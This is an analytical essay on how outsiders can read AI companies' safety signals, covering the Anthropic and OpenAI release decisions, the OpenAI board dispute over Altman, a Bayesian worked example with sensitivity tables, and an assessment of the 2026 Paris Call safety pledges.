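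The paper's main example from business compares two releases. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a long report on the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. The three researchers thought the card was useful to specialists but less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the sensational launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have started.

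Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The researchers counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and praised the company for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

*Decoding Intentions* is right that holding back a product costs a company more than publishing a report about one. But it also claims that Anthropic delayed releasing Claude to promote good norms in the industry, not to recover the lost revenue through a larger market share. The delay alone can't establish that motive. Anthropic was a small company in 2022 and may have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips to serve millions of users. The delay also helped give Anthropic a reputation for restraint, which the paper's praise added to, so the cost may have been what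 the paper calls "reducible", meaning that later gains can offset it.

Anthropic later sent both signals at once. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. The net cost is again uncertain, because Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners, the sort of companies it would want as customers.

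### The paper and OpenAI's board

One of the three researchers, Helen Toner, was also a director of OpenAI. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman complained in an email to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's. The Federal Trade Commission was then investigating OpenAI over a data breach, according to Futurism. A person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) said Altman feared regulators might take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems at OpenAI.

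Altman's worry was about reputation, and he expressed it in private, so it is better evidence than a press release. But he was worried about the criticism, not the system card, so his reaction doesn't show why OpenAI had published the card. Most chief executives under investigation would worry about what a director had published, and one who sincerely believed in his company's safety work would also have thought the comparison unfair.

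Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board. Several people told Bloomberg that while doing so he misrepresented directors' views to one another. One said he had quoted the director Tasha McCauley as saying, "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley objected to that description of her views. OpenAI said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. After the board dismissed him in November, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the dismissal.

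The conflict with Altman began long before Toner's paper. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Ilya Sutskever testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that he had been thinking of acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote. Daily Journal reported Toner's testimony that the board learned from social media about ChatGPT's launch, which her paper criticised. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts McCauley's testimony that Altman was not open enough with the board for it to do its job.

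Altman told the court he disagreed with the former colleagues who had accused him of deceiving them, according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Those claims were about OpenAI's conversion into a business, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

Signals are hard to interpret in practice because the people who know enough to judge a company often work for it, compete with it or sit on its board. Toner knew more about OpenAI than most researchers did, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether friction with its chief executive had affected her judgement. Any director who considered publishing a similar comparison after October 2023 also knew that it might cause such friction.

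### A worked example

LessWrong's *Signaling* quotes a definition of a signal as an action that is "more likely or less costly" if the information it conveys is true. The word "likely" allows an outsider to put numbers on a company's record using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company is sincere ÷ chance of it if the motive is reputational).

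Suppose a company that we think is 50% likely to be sincere publishes a safety pledge that requires almost nothing of it. A sincere company would do this with a probability of 0.95, and one motivated by reputation with a probability of 0.90. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so the pledge raises the probability that the company is sincere only to about 51%.

Next, the company does something costly, such as cancelling a profitable product because of a risk. Suppose a sincere company would do this half the time and one motivated by reputation a tenth of the time. The ratio of 5 raises the odds of sincerity to about 5.3 to 1, or a probability of 84%. A year later, the company weakens a different promise just as keeping it becomes expensive. If a sincere company had a 0.4 probability of doing this and one motivated by reputation had a 0.8 probability, the odds of sincerity would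 halve and the probability would fall to 73%.

The retreat doesn't cancel out the evidence of sincerity from the costly act, because many sincere companies would have retreated too. But every figure in the example is a guess, and some of the guesses strongly affect the conclusion.

| What changes | After the cheap pledge | After the costly act | After the retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 51% | 84% | 73% |
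| The observer starts at 20% | 21% | 57% | 40% |
| The observer starts at 80% | 81% | 95% | 91% |
| A reputational company would do the costly act with a probability of 0.3, not 0.1 | 51% | 64% | 47% |
| A sincere company would retreat with a probability of 0.7, not 0.4 | 51% | 84% | 82% |

A cynic who starts out 20% confident that a company is sincere and an admirer who starts at 80% can agree about every piece of evidence and still end up at 40% and 91%. Much of the argument about Anthropic may come from different starting points like these. The last two rows of the table correspond to real disagreements. A company motivated by reputation is probably more likely to make a large sacrifice just before it sells shares. Holden Karnofsky, in defending Anthropic's retreat from its commitments to pause, in effect argues that a sincere company would probably have done the same.

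Rosenstock warns that a signal's meaning shifts over time, especially under perverse incentives. In September 2023, few companies had a safety framework, so publishing one was at least mildly informative about a company's motive. California now requires large developers to publish one, so they will do it whether they are sincerely concerned or protecting their reputation, and publication barely helps to distinguish the two.

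### Mixed motives and linked evidence

The example assumes that a company is either sincere or motivated purely by reputation, but most real companies are probably neither. Suppose a third, mixed kind cares about harm, but only up to a certain cost. It publishes the pledge with a probability of 0.95, does the costly act with a probability of 0.4 and later retreats with a probability of 0.7. If all three kinds are equally likely initially, the same record implies a 36% chance that the company is sincere, a 14% chance that its motive is purely reputational, and a 50% chance that it is mixed. An observer who left out the mixed kind would put the chance of sincerity at 73%.

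When a company has both motives, it makes more sense to estimate how much it would lose before breaking a pledge than to ask which motive is the real one. The estimate can differ between pledges. A company might accept losing a large contract to keep a pledge about surveillance, but break another pledge to avoid falling six months behind its rivals. A single probability that the company is sincere would hide that difference.

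The arithmetic also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the motive is known. From even odds, three separate acts with a ratio of 5 would bring the probability of sincerity above 99%. If all three came from a single decision, they would count as one and the probability would be 83%. An observer should therefore be careful about separately counting measures that a company announces together, as Anthropic did with its training delay, its waiting period and its pause on releases.

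Suppose a sincere company publicises only half of its sacrifices because it doesn't care about applause, while a reputational company publicises all of them. The chance that outsiders hear of a costly act is then 0.25 for the sincere company and still 0.1 for the reputational one. The ratio of these chances falls from 5 to 2.5, and the probability in the example rises to 73% instead of 84%. An observer who relies on press releases will therefore overestimate what a sacrifice reveals, even though publicity doesn't make the sacrifice smaller.

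For these reasons, the final percentage deserves little trust, but the method is still useful for showing where two people disagree. If one thinks a company motivated by reputation would have had a 10% chance of cancelling the product and the other thinks 50%, they can discuss what the cancellation was worth to the company instead of arguing about its character.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that produced a new joint pledge (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), dated a day later, adds Japan,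 Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The companies can keep these promises with little change to what they do. They promise to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, which the largest companies already did. They will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that rarely lets outsiders test its models could argue that it already complies. They also promise a way to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. That could mean serious engineering to stop a swarm of AI agents, or just being able to switch off the computers. The text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose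 risks a company can't keep below its threshold.

Outsiders would struggle to prove that a signatory had breached the declaration. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Anybody could check these promises if they had deadlines, but the declaration sets none. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so outsiders could tell which companies had missed it. On serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

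Even the official copies differ. In the French and Dutch versions, verification is among the matters on which participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. Where the word does appear, it is in a description of the discussions and not in a commitment, so the omission doesn't change what anyone committed to.

The timing of the Paris pledges is weak evidence that the companies wanted to pre-empt regulation, because Macron's office arranged the meeting for the opening of the Paris Peace Forum and the companies didn't choose the date. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models seven weeks earlier. Anthropic's shares were also due to start trading ten days after the meeting. The companies promised strict compliance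 with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which would be an odd offer if they hoped to avoid such standards, though they would have to obey binding ones anyway.

Mistral is the most interesting signatory to examine for consistency. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) reports that in late September Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused leading AI companies of using the American safety debate as a cover for their "negligence". Six weeks later Mistral signed a safety declaration alongside two of the best-known companies in that debate. Mensch could hold both positions, since someone who thinks his competitors are negligent has good reason to want outsiders to test their models. Mistral's own record is a bigger problem, because in July the AI Safety Index was still recommending that it publish the full framework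 it had promised in Seoul.

The shutdown promise covers conduct that outsiders can't see. If a company fails to build the mechanism for models it uses internally, the public will probably hear of it only from an employee or after an accident. The governments address this in the declaration by promising confidential channels for whistleblowers, but again they give no date.

Some of the signatories' most important competitors, including Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies, never joined, so it is already possible to see whether the signatories keep their promises when rivals haven't made them. Keeping a promise that put them at a serious disadvantage would suggest sincere concern. But these promises require so little that the signatories can keep them without losing anything to Google.

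Signing the Paris Call therefore resembles the easy pledge in the worked example, which raised the probability of sincerity from 50% to 51%. By the same figures, refusing to sign would be much more informative. A sincere company would have a 5% chance of refusing and one motivated by reputation a 10% chance, so a refusal would lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to 33%. But those figures assume that companies refuse only because of how much they care about safety, and Google may have refused for legal or political reasons. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon already covered independent outside testing, so on that point Google had done what the signatories promised to do only "where appropriate".

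The signatories can still make the declaration more informative by doing more than it strictly requires. Britain has since signed, and its AI Security Institute had reportedly not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. If Anthropic and OpenAI give the institute their next models early enough for it to find faults, and delay a release if it finds any, they will have taken on a burden that Google and Meta have not promised to share.
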